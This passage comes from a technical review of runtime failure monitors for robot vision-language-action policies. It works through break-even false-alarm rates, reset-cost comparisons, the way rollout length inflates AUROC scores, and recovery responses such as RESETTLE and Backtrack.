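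On OpenVLA-OFT's changed scenes, the timing of a detector modelled on SAFE was within the range expected from random alarms. The result therefore reflects how early the horizon comes as much as it reflects the monitors. To show that a monitor's timing is useful, researchers need to compare it with random alarms on the same rollouts.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

Even a timely alarm may not be worth acting on if the monitor also interrupts many rollouts that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate when a monitor is worth using if the response to every alarm is to stop, reset the scene and start again.

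In this analysis, a reset costs 1, and the robot's time is priced so that a typical successful attempt costs 0.1. A failed attempt ends in a reset whether or not the monitor raises an alarm, so a correct alarm saves only the time left in that attempt. A false alarm adds a reset and another attempt, both unnecessary.

Let p be the share of attempts that fail and d the share of those failures that the monitor detects. Failures last T_f steps, and correct alarms come at step t_d on average. Each step costs c. The average saving per attempt is then

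$$p\,d\,c\,(T_f-t_d)$$

Let f be the false-alarm rate and t_fa the average step of a false alarm. The interrupted attempts would otherwise have succeeded after T_s steps on average. Let C be the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor. The average loss per attempt from false alarms is

$$(1-p)\,f\,\bigl[\,1 + C - c\,(T_s-t_{\text{fa}})\,\bigr]$$

The formula can use C for the new attempt because, at break-even, completing the task costs the same with or without the monitor. Setting the saving equal to the loss gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

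$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{1 + C - c\,(T_s-t_{\text{fa}})}$$

For example, one simple monitor counts the decisions since the gripper last moved more than 1 cm from one decision to the next. With OpenVLA-OFT in changed scenes, 13.7% of attempts failed. The monitor detected 87.9% of these failures, at step 133 of 220 on average.

A typical success took 97 steps, so c = 0.1/97, or about 0.00103. Each correct alarm saved 87 steps, worth 0.090 resets. False alarms came at step 62 on average, in attempts that would have succeeded at step 116, so each saved 54 steps, worth 0.056 resets. With C = 0.297, a false alarm cost 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.241 resets. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 correct ones, and

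$$f^* = \frac{0.137}{0.863}\cdot\frac{0.879\times 0.090}{1.241} \approx 1.01\%$$

The researchers chose the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, but the rate on test data was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would save about as much time as 11 resets take, but its false alarms would waste about as much as 78 resets take. The time lost per completed task would rise by the equivalent of 0.084 resets, or 28%.

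Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.8% to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5, depending on when the false alarms came. Guaranteeing a rate of 2% with conformal prediction would take at least 49 successful calibration rollouts.

### Good detection scores, higher costs

Other monitors also do worse than never intervening. The table shows how much worse in changed scenes, measured in resets per completed task. The thresholds for the first four monitors were each meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate. The last row is a clock that stops every attempt still running at step 168.

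| Monitor | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions since the gripper last moved | 0.084 | not listed |
| Jerkiness of the commands | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| SAFE-style detector | 0.499 | not run |
| Disagreement among action samples | not run | 0.024 |
| Stop at step 168 | 0.004 | not listed |

The SAFE-style detector ranked failures well, but its threshold transferred poorly to unseen tasks, where its false-alarm rate averaged 26.5%. Sample disagreement had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, close to what would be tolerable for an ideal detector, but its estimated cost was still positive because it fell short of that ideal.

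Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared these costs with the measures researchers normally use to choose a monitor. Results were favourable in 61 of 75 cases across five measures of detection and timing, but in none of 15 cases when costs were compared with those of never intervening. The cases overlap, so they are not independent tests.

The response to an alarm also affected the extra cost, which fell by a factor of 3 to 13 when the alarm triggered the recovery script instead of a reset. Even with the recovery script, no monitor clearly did better than never intervening when the two unweakened policies ran in changed scenes. When the thresholds were chosen to minimize cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response produced no alarms on the test data.

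### Rollout length as a confound

Detection scores can look so good partly because failed rollouts last longer. All 262 failures in the study ran to the 220-step limit. Using only a count of the policy's decisions as the failure score gave an AUROC of 1.0 on every test split, although the count contained no information about what the robot was doing.

Rollout length can also improve the AUROC of a score that doesn't include time. Researchers often represent each rollout by its highest score, and a longer rollout has more chances to produce a high one. Suppose the score is random noise. With a decision every eight steps, a failed rollout of 220 steps has 28 scores and a successful one of 97 steps has 13. The highest of all 41 is in the failed rollout with probability 28/41, so noise would have an AUROC of 0.68. The same effect may help the progress probes of Bhardwaj and colleagues, who also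 use the highest score in each rollout.

When Gu and colleagues tested SAFE, they removed this advantage by comparing rollouts over the same early period. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did this separately for each task, the AUROC of the monitor that tracks gripper movement fell from 0.979 to 0.637. The monitor still predicted failure better than chance, but much less well than the first figure suggests.

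Elapsed time is still a legitimate signal for a monitor, because a robot that has taken much longer than usual is probably failing. With OpenVLA-OFT, the 168-step clock had a lower cost than any of the learned or hand-designed monitors. But by the time a clock can reliably identify a failure, an alarm may save little.

### When failures cost more than time

These results are too limited to show that runtime monitors are not worth using with a good policy. The study was run in simulation, every failure was a timeout, and the only recovery script was crude. In the cost model, a failure causes no damage, only some lost time and a reset, so an early alarm can save little.

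Counting the robot's time on a typical success as 0.5 resets instead of 0.1 did not change the result. The monitor that tracks gripper movement still added 0.055 resets per completed task.

Damage would make a much larger difference. As an illustration, suppose every failure that runs to the end causes damage worth five resets, and every correct alarm prevents it. The other numbers are the same as in the OpenVLA-OFT example. Each correct alarm now saves 5.09 resets instead of 0.09. The expected cost C rises from 0.30 to 1.09, because a new attempt can also end in damage, so a false alarm costs 2.04 resets. The break-even rate becomes

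$$f^* = \frac{0.137}{0.863}\cdot\frac{0.879\times 5.09}{2.04} \approx 35\%$$

The same monitor, with its 7.25% false-alarm rate, would now be well worth using. It would break even if the damage were equivalent to only about 0.6 resets.

This illustration favors the monitor because it assumes that every correct alarm comes in time. With damage equal to five resets, the monitor would break even when about one correct alarm in five prevented the damage. Depending on the task, an alarm at step 133 might come soon enough to stop an arm from knocking over a glass, or too late because the glass broke at step 60.

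In some tasks, even an accurate early warning can't prevent the damage. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested a simulated arm pushing a cube on a table. A learned estimator predicted falls with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in most settings. But in one difficult setting, the cube fell in 95% of trials whether the robot had no safety controller, a learned one or one with perfect information, because the robot didn't have enough physical control to keep the cube on the table.

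Monitors are also more useful when the policy fails more often. The factor p/(1 − p) in the break-even formula is 0.16 when 13.7% of attempts fail and 0.52 when 34% do. In the RESCUE experiments with weakened policies, the SAFE-style detector reduced costs in three of six evaluations. The largest saving was 0.043 resets per completed task, in a setting where 34% of attempts failed.

However, a monitor can add resets even when failures are frequent. With the strongest noise, an ideal detector could have had a false-alarm rate of up to about 10% without adding resets. The monitor that tracks gripper movement had a rate of 9.7% but still added 0.26 resets per task, because it missed some failures and detected others late.

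### Responses that make false alarms cheap

Many more false alarms are acceptable if the monitor's response barely disturbs a good rollout. *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) samples two action chunks at each decision and intervenes when the two differ greatly twice in a row. It finds a similar moment in a successful demonstration, moves the robot toward the demonstrated position for one control step, and returns control to the policy. Computing this correction takes 84 milliseconds.

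With a VLA called QwenPI on LIBERO-Plus, the monitor triggered in 78% to 100% of failed rollouts and 9% to 43% of successful ones, depending on how the scene had changed. Stopping and resetting at every alarm would therefore interrupt many rollouts that would have succeeded. Here the response was to move the arm toward a familiar position, and overall success rose from 80.2% to 84.6%. Most of the gain came from rollouts with a changed starting pose, as one would expect from this response. Success in those rollouts rose from 61.0% to 82.4%, compared with a gain of at most 4.2 percentage points for any other kind of change.

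The method also helped on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts at each of four tasks. QwenPI's average score rose from 66.7% to 78.8%, and another policy's rose from 86.3% to 92.9%, counting partial credit on one task. These gains come from the monitor and the correction together, so they don't show how much of the improvement depended on intervening at the right moments.

Landeg and Tambe (2026) use a larger response in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*. A small network estimates the probability of failure from the VLA's internal features. When the probability is high, the arm retraces its recent motion, reversing its gripper commands, and the policy tries again. The table gives the simulation results on LIBERO-Long.

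| Policy | Success without Backtrack | Success with Backtrack | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

With π0-FAST, Backtrack triggered in 33.7% of rollouts, although only 14.7% failed without it. It therefore probably caused an unnecessary retreat in at least a fifth of the rollouts that would have succeeded without it. Most of those rollouts must still have succeeded, since overall success rose by 7 percentage points.

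Landeg and Tambe gave the robot plenty of time to try again. They doubled the usual time limits, with and without Backtrack, and the first alarm on LIBERO-Long came with more than 800 of the 1,040 steps left on average. In RESCUE, the limit was only 220 steps, and the recovery script used 20 or 30 of them. The two studies also measure different things. Landeg and Tambe count completed tasks, so a retreat that lengthens an otherwise successful rollout lowers their count only if it makes the robot run out of steps.

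Even with a cheap response, the benefit depends on how often the policy fails. Let F be the share of rollouts that fail without help and S the share that succeed. If the response rescues a fraction c of the failures and spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

$$cF - bS$$

On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 succeeded in 99.2% of rollouts without intervention, so turning 1% of those successes into failures would lose more rollouts than rescuing every failure could gain. The effect of an alarm also depends on how the robot responds. On LIBERO-Long, with an alarm threshold of 0.90, a fixed retreat of 50 steps raised π0.5's success rate by 0.8 percentage points. Retreats of 50 to 150 steps lowered it by 1.9 points, possibly because the longer retreats used up too much of the remaining time.
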